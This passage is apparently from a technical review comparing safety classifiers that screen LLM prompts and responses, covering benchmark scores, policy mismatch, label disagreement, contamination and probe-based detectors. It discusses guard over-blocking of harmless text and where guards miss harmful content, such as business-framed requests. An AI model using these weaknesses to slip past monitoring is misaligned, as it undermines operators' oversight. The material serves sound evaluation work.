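| WildGuard 7B | 86.3 | 83.5 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 78.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 71.1 | 82.4 | 63.7 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 73.1 | 75.1 |
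| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 84.3 | 86.9 | 59.0 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 72.9 | 77.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.9 | 65.7 | 44.7 | 70.3 | 68.2 | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 64.8 | 76.8 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 70.0 | 60.3 | 64.2 |

The choice of dataset affects the score more than the choice among the leading guards. In the first four rows, the scores in any column differ by at most 7.3 points, but each guard's scores differ by at least 16 points between its best and worst datasets. All ten rows have their lowest score on SafeRLHF. Its responses may be harder to judge, but F1 also falls when harm is rarer or when the labels follow a different policy from the guard's.

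An F1 of 85% on one dataset therefore can't be compared with 70% on another. Differences between guards on the same dataset are more informative. Llama Guard 3 is only about two points behind the best guard on HarmBench but 26 points behind on SafeRLHF, so testing it on HarmBench alone would not have revealed the larger gap.

Scores can also vary between papers. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 for several of the same guards. Its scores for Llama Guard 3 are within about half a point of those from Zhu and colleagues on all four datasets the papers share. But its score for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma on SafeRLHF is 47.1%, while Zhu and colleagues report 52.8%. Different samples, instructions or thresholds could cause a gap like that, so a lead of one or two points means little if the scores come from different papers.

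On XSTest responses, *ConsisGuard* reports scores of 94.7% for WildGuard, 87.7% for Llama Guard 3 and 73.9% for ShieldGemma 9B. The "defensive" version of Aegis Guard, an older guard, scored 52.8% on XSTest but 74.7% on BeaverTails.

The order also changes on newer responses. WildGuard has a higher weighted average than PolyGuard and Nemotron in the table above, but on the final responses in TRACE, Wu and colleagues report 69.9% for WildGuard, 84.2% for the largest PolyGuard and 80.8% for a Nemotron guard. WildGuard is at least 11 points behind both on the English part too, so language doesn't explain the change.

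The best guard on TRACE, YuFeng-XGuard 8B, had an F1 of 86.1%. It missed 10.6% of the unsafe final responses and flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. F1 alone does not show how many safe responses a guard would block. The false-positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because many of the safe responses in TRACE answer dangerous prompts.

### How an average picks a winner

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* presents ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard that outputs only a label. The guard turns the prompt, the response and any image into one vector. Its score depends on that vector's cosine similarity to two learned reference vectors for safe content and four for harmful content. Training uses ordinary binary labels.

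The paper compares ResponseGuard with GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guard that writes out its reasoning, and with "Eco", a variant that writes less. ResponseGuard has the highest overall average at 77.31, followed by Eco at 77.14 and GuardReasoner-VL at 76.56. These averages include one dataset with images, while the table covers only the text datasets. The equal-weight averages are again added for this report.

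| Guard model | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | WildGuardTest | Weighted average | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResponseGuard 2B | 83.4 | 69.6 | 86.3 | 91.9 | 75.4 | 79.71 | 81.32 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 85.8 | 66.4 | 85.2 | 93.1 | 76.1 | 78.83 | 81.32 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B Eco | 84.7 | 67.0 | 85.4 | 93.6 | 77.4 | 79.31 | 81.62 |

ResponseGuard scores highest on SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, which contain about two thirds of the text responses. Both reasoning guards beat it on the other three datasets. When all five datasets are weighted equally, the Eco reasoning guard scores highest, and ResponseGuard and the full reasoning guard tie at 81.32.

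An operator would do better to look at scores on the datasets closest to its own traffic than at either average. Weighting by size gives each response about the same influence, but a dataset's size reflects how many examples its makers collected or a researcher sampled, not how often an operator will see that kind of response. Weighting datasets equally gives a small dataset as much influence as a large one, even though the small one's score is less certain.

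The differences are also small in absolute terms. If half of the 602 HarmBench responses were harmful and each guard made as many false alarms as misses, the reasoning guard's 2.4-point lead there would amount to about 14 responses. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* also takes the reasoning guards' scores from their official release instead of rerunning the guards.

The same guard can get different averages even when its scores on shared datasets are nearly identical. Zhu and colleagues also tested GuardReasoner-VL 3B, and their results on the four shared datasets are within 1.4 points of those above, but their average for text responses is 75.75, about three points lower. They used only 500 responses from BeaverTails, on which the guard does well, so that dataset has little weight in their average. They also used Aegis 2.0 in place of XSTest.

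Averages are even harder to interpret if papers compute F1 differently. Zaratiana and colleagues rank their small encoder, GLiGuard, second among seven guards on responses, with an average of 82.7 to Qwen3Guard's 84.1. On SafeRLHF, GLiGuard scored 84.5 and no other guard exceeded 70.5. Zaratiana and colleagues describe all their results as macro-averaged F1, which is the mean of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. But their scores for the other guards closely match the harmful-class F1 that Zhu and colleagues report. On SafeRLHF, for example, they give WildGuard 64.2, and Zhu and colleagues give it 64.5. If only GLiGuard's scores are macro-averaged, that difference may explain its second place.

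A good average is also a poor predictor of how a guard behaves in a particular use. When ResponseGuard checked responses one sentence at a time, it stopped 95.0% of the harmful ones before they finished and withheld 87.7% of their text. It typically stopped them 7% of the way through. At the same threshold, it also interrupted 28.5% of the harmless responses, which would make most assistants frustrating to use.

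### When the guard and the dataset follow different policies

A classifier can apply its own policy perfectly and still score lower if the dataset's labels follow a different policy. Qwen3Guard shows this unusually clearly because its strict and loose modes differ only in whether "controversial" responses count as unsafe.

Zhu and colleagues report that switching the 8-billion-parameter version from loose to strict raises its F1 on SafeRLHF from 63.4% to 70.7%, lowers it on WildGuardTest from 80.2% to 79.2%, and barely changes it on Aegis 2.0. The model is the same in both settings, so the SafeRLHF labels seem to fit a broader definition of harm.

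On prompts, strict mode instead lowers F1, from 81.4% to 64.1% on ToxicChat and from 80.9% to 68.5% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Loose mode scores more than seven points higher on average across all the text prompt sets, while strict mode scores about two and a half points higher on responses. A developer could therefore truthfully report either mode as better by choosing the task.

Adding categories to a policy can have similar effects. GLiGuard has a basic safety label and a separate set of harm categories. Zaratiana and colleagues tested a rule that marks a response as unsafe if either the label or the categories flag it. Compared with the safety label alone, the rule raised F1 on HarmBench by 2.1 points but lowered it on SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and XSTest by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The average F1 stayed at 82.7.

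Policy mismatch probably also explains some of the lowest scores in the main table. ShieldGemma's policy covers four areas: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. BeaverTails has 14 categories. If a dataset labels a response harmful for invading someone's privacy, that response may fall outside ShieldGemma's policy. But the number of categories is only a rough guide to how well a policy matches a dataset. Llama Guard 3 also has 14 categories, and it scores slightly lower than ShieldGemma on BeaverTails, so the two lists may define harm differently.

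A low score on a broad dataset may not matter to someone choosing a guard to block high-risk responses. A guard that ignores insults and copyright violations scores lower on such a dataset, but it could still catch every response that gives real help with a weapon. To find out, the tester would have to relabel the responses under a policy that covers only high-risk content.

### Labels that depend on the judge

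Even under a single policy, the labels depend on which person or model assigns them. For *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected more than 7.1 million responses from 21 open-weight models. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, then used the same instructions to sort the responses into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers.

The judges' estimates of how often models refuse harmless prompts had a correlation of 0.990, but their estimates of how often models give unsafe answers to harmful prompts had a correlation of only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first judge found unsafe answers to 0.11% of the harmful prompts and the second to 1.12%, about ten times as many.

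The correlation may be low partly because unsafe answers were rare. On one of the four benchmarks, the first judge rated fewer than 0.3% of answers unsafe for most models, which left little variation to correlate. Still, a tenfold difference is hard to dismiss. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the judges disagreed mostly about answers that begin with a safety warning, include partial disclaimers or help only indirectly, and output safety classifiers face the same borderline cases.

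Suppose the second judge labelled as unsafe every Llama-3.1-8B answer that the first judge did. A classifier that agreed perfectly with the second judge would score 100% on that judge's labels. If the same responses were scored with the first judge's labels, the classifier's recall would still be 100%, but only about one in ten of its blocks would count as correct, and its F1 would be 18%.

Most benchmarks contain far more harmful responses than that, which makes the effect smaller. Human labels have the same problem, though, as the disagreement between the two annotators in the study by Mishra and colleagues showed. If a dataset's labels are that uncertain, a one-point difference between two guards may only reflect which one agrees with the annotators more often.

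### Training on related data

Many guards were trained on data made by the same people who made the test. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists several examples. WildGuard was trained on WildGuardTrain, BeaverDam on BeaverTails, and Aegis Guard on an earlier Aegis dataset. PolyGuard's training data includes machine translations of the WildGuard collection.

Developers normally keep the test responses out of the training data, but the training and test parts of a collection usually share sources, style and labelling policy. A guard trained on one part therefore has an advantage on the other that it won't have on an operator's traffic. Contamination, where test items end up in the training data, is a more serious problem.

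Training on related data doesn't guarantee a good score. Zhu and colleagues trained two versions of their own guard partly on BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard data. These scored 72.8% and 72.3% on BeaverTails, compared with 84.1% for WildGuard. The comparisons in the next section account for training data more directly by training different classifiers on the same data.

The most striking evidence of an accuracy gap between public and new test items comes from tests on prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests contamination may be the cause, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it.

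Another explanation is the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything would therefore do much better on the public set, even if neither set was in its training data.

The published figures make it possible to check this by separating out the harmful prompts. The paper gives each guard's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts overall, as well as its accuracy on the public and new sets. Because the number of correct verdicts on the 10 new harmless prompts is unknown, the results are ranges. (The paper's counts of harmless prompts by source add up to 610, but its accuracy figures fit the stated total of 510.)

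| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Recall, public harmful prompts | Recall, new harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

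The mix of prompts explains all of Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop in accuracy, since its recall on harmful prompts was about the same in both sets. A large gap remains for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the newer Granite Guardian, so something else must have made the new prompts harder for them.

Something other than contamination could still explain that. The new prompts mostly present a request as part of ordinary work, such as research or corporate security, whereas many of the public ones are openly harmful. Young wrote the new prompts to test that style of attack and may have favoured attacks that seemed likely to work. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of about eight points.

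The labels may also be too strict. One printed example of a new prompt that guards should block is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" Many policies would allow that question, so a guard that passes it may be right. Two annotators agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they may have shared a stricter view than the guards' developers.

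These results also may not apply to output safety classifiers. An innocent-sounding request can produce a plainly dangerous response, and a guard that reads the response has more information to judge by. Qwen3Guard-8B ranked third of 18 guards on the new responses in TRACE, with an F1 of 83.6%, so its performance does not appear to have collapsed there.

TRACE isn't a clean test of overlap either, because its prompts are public, although its responses are new. All of its unsafe prompts come from the S-Eval dataset, which shares five authors with YuFeng-XGuard, the guard with the highest score. That doesn't show that the guard trained on those prompts, but a fully independent test would use prompts that no guard's developers had seen.

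### Grading responses by severity

Most of these datasets give every harmful response the same weight. Suppose a test has 400 harmful responses, 100 at each of four levels of severity. One guard misses 80 of the mildest responses and another misses 80 of the most severe. Both have a recall of 80%, but the second is much worse at preventing serious harm.

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test set that can be used to distinguish such guards. It has 988 examples covering 11 topics, including weapons, privacy and self-harm. Severity ranges from level 0, which is safe, to level 4, which is the most harmful. For invasions of privacy, a response that only discusses the subject is at level 1, one with general instructions is at level 2, one with detailed instructions is at level 3, and one with instructions someone could act on directly is at level 4. The rubrics also include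 factors such as whether a response warns against or encourages the harm, and whether it targets one person or a group.

The researchers first trained a Llama 3 model on 300 harmful responses so that it would answer dangerous questions. Other models then rewrote each answer at all four levels, and human annotators kept only the rewrites that matched the rubric for their level. Part of this collection went into the test set, and the rest helped train models that produced more training examples for BingoGuard, the team's own guard. BingoGuard has an advantage on this test because its training examples came from a similar process.

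Yin and colleagues found that existing guards had trouble with less severe responses and were often overconfident about mild ones. They also found that a guard's probability of "unsafe" was only weakly related to how severe a response was. Raising the threshold on an ordinary guard to block only high-risk responses could therefore let severe ones through as well as mild ones. The score reflects the guard's confidence that a response breaks the policy, which can be high even for a minor insult.

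A guard can instead learn to predict the severity level. *PKU-SafeRLHF* reports results for a classifier trained to do this with three levels. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Severity level | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | Approximate share of test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (minor) | 47% | 52% | 1.2% | 3% |
| II | 85% | 77% | 6.9% | 21% |
| III (severe) | 64% | 71% | 2.7% | 9% |

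Recall here is the share of responses at each level that the classifier assigned to exactly that level. Recall for level III, the most severe, is 64%, so an operator that blocks only level III would miss 36% of those responses. An operator that also blocks level II would stop any that the classifier labelled as level II, so the share reaching the user could be lower than 36%.

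## Comparisons of classifier types on the same model and data

Published guard models differ in size, training data and policy as well as in how they compute a score, so comparing them can't show which type of classifier works best. A matched comparison changes only the classifier and keeps the hidden states, training examples, tuning effort, threshold rule and test set the same, because each of these can affect the result as much as the classifier does.

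Llorente-Saguer applied the same fitting method to different hidden states. On four chat models, average recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 0.69 with the hidden state at the last token of the raw prompt, 0.81 with the highest value of each coordinate across all tokens, and 0.91 with the last token of the prompt in the model's chat format. A direction fitted on the base version of Gemma 3 had a recall of only 0.18 on the chat version, while one fitted on the chat version reached 0.75.

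Training examples and labels can matter even more. Li and Zhan compared their OutGuard classifier with LoD, a detector built to judge inputs. On the LLaVA 1.6 model, LoD had an AUROC of 0.616 and OutGuard had 0.973. When the researchers retrained LoD on OutGuard's examples, with labels that described the responses, it reached 0.947, so most of the original gap came from the data and labels.

Results also depend on whether the tester uses a classifier's verdict or its probabilities. Ganguly and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on OffensEval, a collection of social media posts. At 95% recall, its false-positive rate was 100% with the verdict alone and 70% with the probabilities. A verdict has only two possible values, so it gives the tester one useful threshold. If that threshold catches less than 95% of the harmful texts, the tester can reach 95% only by flagging everything.

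Tuning should be equally thorough for every classifier, since trying more layers or settings for one gives it an advantage. The harmful and harmless test texts should come from the same sources, because otherwise a classifier can score well by recognising where a text came from.

### Three scoring rules on twelve models

Llorente-Saguer met most of these conditions in a study of prompts. The 12 models had 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters and came from four families, each with a base version, a chat version and a version edited to suppress refusals. For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted the classifiers on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, then tested them on 670 harmful prompts from three collections and 750 harmless prompts from two.

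The simplest classifier uses the mean-difference direction. A second classifier starts with that direction and adjusts it to increase

(1/(n₊n₋)) Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(w · (xᵢ − xⱼ))

Here *w* is the direction, σ is the sigmoid function, and the sums pair each of the n₊ harmful examples xᵢ with each of the n₋ harmless examples xⱼ. A pair contributes 0.88 if the harmful example scores 2 points higher than the harmless one, and 0.12 if it scores 2 points lower. The formula is a smooth version of AUROC, so training directly optimizes the ranking of harmful examples above harmless ones. The third classifier is trained on the same objective but scores a prompt by the angle between the prompt's hidden state and a learned reference direction.

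The table gives averages over the 12 models for these three classifiers, followed by results for four existing ones on the same prompts.

| Classifier | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised direction | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Mean difference | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Angle rule | 0.962 | 0.607 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.932 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 0.576 |
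| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.939 | 0.304 |

The optimised direction caught nine percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the mean difference did, although their AUROCs were almost the same and the two directions were only 9° apart on average. Both classifiers use a weighted sum of the hidden state, so this result is a comparison between ways of learning the weights, not between binary and geometric scoring. The result also depends on the amount of data, because the mean difference stopped improving at about 50 examples per class, while the optimised direction was still improving at 100.

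Ranking prompts by angle is equivalent to ranking them by cosine, so the angle rule is a linear classifier like Latent Guard, but applied to hidden states scaled to length 1. It therefore ignores the length of the hidden state. Its training also starts from a different direction, the average harmless prompt. Either difference could explain its lower recall.

The choice of layer may also have put the angle rule at a disadvantage. For each model, the study tested every classifier at the layer where the mean difference did best on a validation set. On the three Qwen2.5 models, both direction-based classifiers had AUROCs below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20, while the angle rule stayed above 0.95. The angle rule would have ranked first at any of those layers.

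Having harmful examples mattered much more than the choice between these three rules. Llorente-Saguer also tried a one-class rule, which uses only harmless examples and measures the angle between a prompt and the average harmless prompt. Its AUROC was below 0.78 and its recall below 0.05 on every model.

### Why ShieldGemma's 0.30 is not a like-for-like result

ShieldGemma, a guard model with 9 billion parameters, had a recall of 0.304, lower than that of a simple direction in a small model, but the directions had an advantage. AdvBench and Alpaca supplied all their training examples and 870 of the 1,420 test prompts. ShieldGemma had no such training, and its policy covers only four areas of harm. It also computes its score from its own hidden states, so the comparison changes the model, the training data and the policy along with the classifier.

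The optimised direction did somewhat worse on benchmarks that the study had not used to fit it. Its average AUROC for distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless Alpaca prompts was 0.992 on AdvBench but about 0.96 on HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 were also used as released, and both beat all three fitted classifiers, so ShieldGemma's low recall on these prompts does not apply to guard models in general. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 may have had their own advantage if their training data resembled these public collections.

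### Trained boundaries against class averages

Sim and Park provide a cleaner comparison of trained weights and class averages, again on prompts. They used nine chat models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and prompts from seven safety benchmarks. The two methods differ only in the rule they use at every layer to score the hidden state at the last prompt token, and both combine the layer scores with logistic regression.

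Trained linear boundaries at every layer gave an average AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.911 for mean-difference directions, which are computed from class averages, at every layer. A trained boundary at only the best layer reached 0.941, still higher than the mean-difference result from all layers.

Geometry-Lite, which also uses distances to class averages and nearest neighbours, had an AUROC of 0.955, so these distances added almost nothing to the trained boundaries on familiar benchmarks.

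On the hardest of the benchmarks left out of training, class averages separated harmful from harmless prompts more reliably than trained boundaries did. An operator who expects new kinds of attack might therefore prefer class averages, even though they do worse on a standard test.

### One-class rules on a model's own responses

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tested one-class rules on the hidden states of six models. Each model answered every input, and the researchers recorded its hidden state at the last token of the response. They trained each rule only on safe examples, drawn from a pool of about 206,000 per model, and used a linear probe trained on both safe and unsafe examples as a reference.

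Some of the rules use sparse features from an autoencoder, as *NExT-Guard* does. One, here called the frequency mask, groups the safe examples into clusters and keeps only the features that are active most often. It then sums how far a response is from the nearest cluster centre on each of those features. Another, the learned mask, adapts the autoencoder to each cluster and measures how poorly the adapted autoencoder reconstructs the response's hidden state.

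The table averages the results for the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. The unsafe test inputs cover harmful requests, hateful text and jailbreaks.

| Classifier | Harmful training examples | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.99 | 94% |
| Learned mask | No | 0.91 | 62% |
| Mixture of normal distributions | No | 0.90 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.89 | 48% |
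| Frequency mask | No | 0.90 | 47% |
| One-class support vector machine | No | 0.86 | 44% |

The one-class rules had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.08 below the probe's, which Chen and colleagues attribute to not knowing the harms in advance. The gap looks much larger in recall. Even the best one-class rule for each model had recall 22 to 45 percentage points below the probe's.

The benefit of sparse features depends on the distance rule. Straight-line distance to the nearest cluster centre had an average AUROC of 0.692 in a space learned from the hidden states and 0.806 in the sparse features. The frequency mask, which also adds up absolute differences instead, reached 0.904. But Mahalanobis distance reached 0.893 on the ordinary hidden states, so sparse features mostly narrowed the gap between simpler distances and Mahalanobis distance.

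The paper attributes its results to local sparsity, meaning that similar texts share a small set of active features, but one of its tests fits this explanation poorly. When the researchers chose the most frequent features separately for each cluster instead of using a single list for all clusters, the average AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790.

The probe's lead may also come partly from recognising refusals. The paper describes its BeaverTails category as requests for harmful content. If the labels follow the requests, a refusal counts as unsafe, and a probe could score well without being good at detecting dangerous answers. The probe was also trained on labelled unsafe examples, so the comparison doesn't test the main argument for one-class rules, which is that they can catch harms missing from the training data.

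Another test supports the objection that one-class rules confuse unusual text with harmful text. Chen and colleagues added harmless examples from two sources not used to fit the rules. The frequency mask's AUROC then ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across the six models. On three models it was below 0.5, which means harmless examples tended to score as more suspicious than harmful ones.

Adjusting the scores in each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, largely fixed this. The frequency mask's AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986, about the same as the probe's. However, the adjusted method needs harmful examples, so it is no longer a one-class rule. The adjustment also used examples from the new harmless sources, which made the test easier.

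### Recognising harm or recognising the corpus

*Trust The Typical*, the one-class method of Ganguly and colleagues, had a false-positive rate of 2.0% at 95% recall on OffensEval. The paper compares this with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a guard model it calls the best baseline, but its own results include lower rates for Google's Perspective API (51.7%) and PolyGuard (53.2%). On another collection, Civil Comments, the Perspective API had a lower rate than *Trust The Typical*, at 14.1% against 17.2%.

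The larger problem is that the harmful texts in the OffensEval test are social media posts, while the harmless ones are mostly instructions to AI assistants. A detector that could only tell posts from instructions would score very well on it, but would also block friendly posts.

OR-Bench is a fairer test because its harmless and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark. Ganguly and colleagues used 3,500 of its harmless prompts, which sound dangerous, as the safe reference set. The table gives the false-positive rate at 95% recall on both tests.

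| Detector | OffensEval | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| *Trust The Typical*, one-class support vector machine | 2.0% | 25.2% |
| *Trust The Typical*, mixture of normal distributions | 2.5% | 22.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, verdict only | 100% | 14.8% |
| DuoGuard | 75.2% | 43.5% |
| PolyGuard | 53.2% | 53.2% |

Compared with OffensEval, *Trust The Typical*'s false-positive rate was roughly ten times as high on OR-Bench, where Llama Guard did better. PolyGuard's rate was the same on both datasets and DuoGuard's was lower on OR-Bench, so the increase is probably not just because OR-Bench is harder. The detector may have been using the source of the text on OffensEval, which would produce this pattern. Policy could also explain some of it, since a guard that targets dangerous requests is unlikely to flag a rude post.

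Recognising the corpus can't be the whole explanation, though, because the method still had an AUROC of up to 0.934 on OR-Bench, slightly above DuoGuard's 0.931 and Llama Guard's 0.891. The result supports one-class rules as a reasonable option when the safe reference set closely matches the harmless traffic, but it doesn't support the claim of a 37-fold reduction in false alarms.

The low false-positive rates also depend on testing many similar texts together, because two of the method's four features, recall and coverage, depend on the rest of the test batch. In an ablation on four test sets, removing these two features raised the false-positive rate at 95% recall from between 0.1% and 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. Harmful posts in these tests have many harmful neighbours. A single harmful response among thousands of ordinary ones would have mostly ordinary neighbours, so the two features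 might help much less.

Using the detector on responses while a model was writing them added 1.5% to 6% to the running time. This experiment measured speed, not how many harmful responses the detector caught.

### A geometric rule against guard models

*HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a geometric rule with two guard models on the same test items. The rule uses a small, unmodified encoder and, like Qiu and Li's prototype rule, compares a text with the nearest harmful and harmless reference points. The table gives AUROC.

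| Test set | HoloAegis | WildGuard 7B | ShieldGemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.987 | 0.789 | 0.340 |
| ToxicChat | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.862 |
| XSTest | 0.625 | 0.982 | 0.798 |

HoloAegis did better than WildGuard on HarmBench, matched it on ToxicChat and did much worse on XSTest. Li and colleagues explain that harmful requests in HarmBench lie close together in the encoder's space, while the difference between safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest depends on context. This is plausible, because "How do I kill a Python process?" shares most of its wording with a violent question, and a rule based on overall similarity may not separate the two.

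The win on HarmBench is less convincing. HoloAegis built its reference points from labelled training data for each benchmark, whereas the guards were not trained on these test sets. Llorente-Saguer's results also suggest that WildGuard can detect HarmBench's harmful prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, it missed only about three of that study's 670 harmful prompts, 200 of which came from HarmBench. WildGuard's low score in the HoloAegis test must depend on which requests and harmless texts the researchers included.

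ShieldGemma's AUROC of 0.340 raises the same question. Li and colleagues attribute it to harms that ShieldGemma's policy omits, such as copyright violations. Such a gap could easily lower the AUROC to about 0.5, but a score well below 0.5 suggests something unusual about the test set.

HoloAegis also had an AUROC of 1.000 on a benchmark of false statements by AI models, with only 30 reference points per class. A general-purpose encoder's embeddings shouldn't separate true statements from false ones this easily, so the two classes in that benchmark probably differ in style or source.

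The September 2026 version of the paper replaced guard scores taken from other papers with new tests on the same items. It also withdrew a breakdown by type of harm because the researchers couldn't trace the numbers to any experimental record. In the new breakdown, AUROC was 0.960 for sexual content but 0.798 for illegal acts, the category closest to practical help with serious harm. HoloAegis scored the prompts, although the human labels were for the responses.

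Combining the two types of classifier had mixed results. The researchers sent texts with uncertain geometric scores to WildGuard. On ToxicChat, where the two classifiers were equally good, AUROC rose from about 0.96 to 0.975. On XSTest it rose to 0.94, but only because 96% of the texts went to WildGuard. On HarmBench it fell from 0.99 to 0.84 because WildGuard was the weaker classifier on that dataset.

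### What contrastive training adds

To test the effect of contrastive training, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, trained two versions of a classifier, one with a contrastive term in its loss and one without. They wrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several forms, including a prompt, a response, a conversation and a log of an AI agent using tools, and further trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model on these texts.

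The contrastive term in UniGuard's loss pulls different forms of the same case together and pushes all other cases away. A linear layer still produces the verdict, so UniGuard combines contrastive training with binary scoring. Another term in the loss discourages the guard from being more or less confident than its accuracy justifies. The table gives F1 for all four combinations of the two terms on ATBench, which contains agent logs, and on two tests of whether behaviour violates a given policy.

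| Extra terms in the loss | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and confidence | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| Contrastive only | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| Confidence only | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 48.2 |
| Neither | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |

Pham and colleagues report that removing the contrastive term lowers F1 by 20.5 points on average, which is the difference between the first and third rows. The difference between the second and fourth rows is only 13.5 points. The confidence term seems to lower F1 when the contrastive term is missing, which inflates the larger figure. A gain of 13.5 points is still substantial.

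The contrastive term also improved retrieval of other forms of the same case. A text's nearest neighbour was another form of its case 43.1% of the time with the contrastive term, 18.1% without it, and 3.0% with the original Qwen3Guard model. Retrieval is close to what the contrastive term trains the model to do, so this improvement doesn't by itself show that the model detects harm better.

UniGuard's better retrieval came with better classification of unfamiliar formats, but not of ordinary model responses. Over four standard response sets, its average F1 was 77.5, compared with 77.8 for the original Qwen3Guard model. These figures compare the whole method with its starting point, so they don't isolate the effect of the contrastive term, but they provide no evidence that it helps with text the original guard could already classify.

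Two other experiments suggest that pushing different classes apart isn't the important part. When the researchers replaced the contrastive term with one that only encourages the guard to treat different forms of a case consistently, the average F1 was 68.4, almost the same as before. The average fell to 49.6 when they instead pulled every text towards a shared reference point for its class, which is closer to usual contrastive training, where all harmful texts are grouped together.

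Li and Zhan tested the contrastive term in OutGuard on responses from models that accept images. The labels describe the responses, so they match the task of an output safety classifier. They scored OutGuard by adding the share of harmful responses it missed to the share of harmless ones it blocked, so a perfect classifier scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. The full version scored 0.13, while the reported score without the contrastive term was 2.

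That jump doesn't measure how much the contrastive term helps. Without the term, no layer's classifier passed OutGuard's validation cut-off, so the researchers assigned the worst possible score, although layers that narrowly failed could still have worked well. Removing either of two other components had the same effect. When they halved the term's weight instead of removing it, the score changed only from 0.130 to 0.144. Keeping the same layers in every version would have given a more useful comparison.

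Although OutGuard did well on its main test, it had an over-refusal rate of 58% with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen 3.5 on harmless XSTest prompts, to which the researchers had added images. The retrained version of LoD did worse, with 71% and 100%, but OutGuard's rates would also be unacceptable in a general assistant.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these studies tests binary, contrastive and geometric classifiers on the same set of graded responses. Chen and colleagues use hidden states from responses but don't test contrastive training. Li and Zhan use labelled responses but don't fit a geometric rule to the labels. Most of the other results are for prompts rather than responses.

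A suitable experiment would start with one open-weight model that answers each of several thousand prompts many times, with and without jailbreaks. Graders would judge how much each response would actually help someone cause serious harm. The researchers would keep only the prompts that produced both harmful and harmless responses, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt or its source. They would save the model's hidden states once and use them for every classifier.

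They would then prepare two versions of each response's vector, one from a small network trained with cross-entropy and one from an identical network trained with a contrastive loss. The network needs at least one nonlinear layer, because a linear probe on top of a purely linear network is equivalent to a linear probe on the original hidden states.

The researchers would fit a linear probe, a mean-difference direction, a two-class Mahalanobis rule, a rule with several prototypes and a one-class rule on each version. Every method would get the same examples and the same number of tuning attempts, but the one-class rule would fit its scores using only the harmless examples. The tests should cover several training set sizes, since Llorente-Saguer found that more data helped one method but not another.

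Each classifier would get its threshold from the same calibration set of harmless responses. With 5,000 responses in that set, a threshold chosen for a 1% false positive rate would usually have an actual rate between about 0.7% and 1.3% on similar text. The main result would be recall on three sets of new harmful responses: familiar kinds of harm, kinds left out of training, and responses to new jailbreaks. A separate set of unusual but harmless responses would measure false positives on unfamiliar text.

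If contrastive training raised recall by a similar amount under every scoring rule, the gain would come from the vectors. The prototype rule's advantage would come from geometric scoring if it beat the linear probe both with and without contrastive training. The one-class rule gives up the harmful examples, which would be justified only if it did better on the harms left out of training without blocking many more of the unusual harmless responses.

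## How much harm a classifier prevents beyond the model's own refusals

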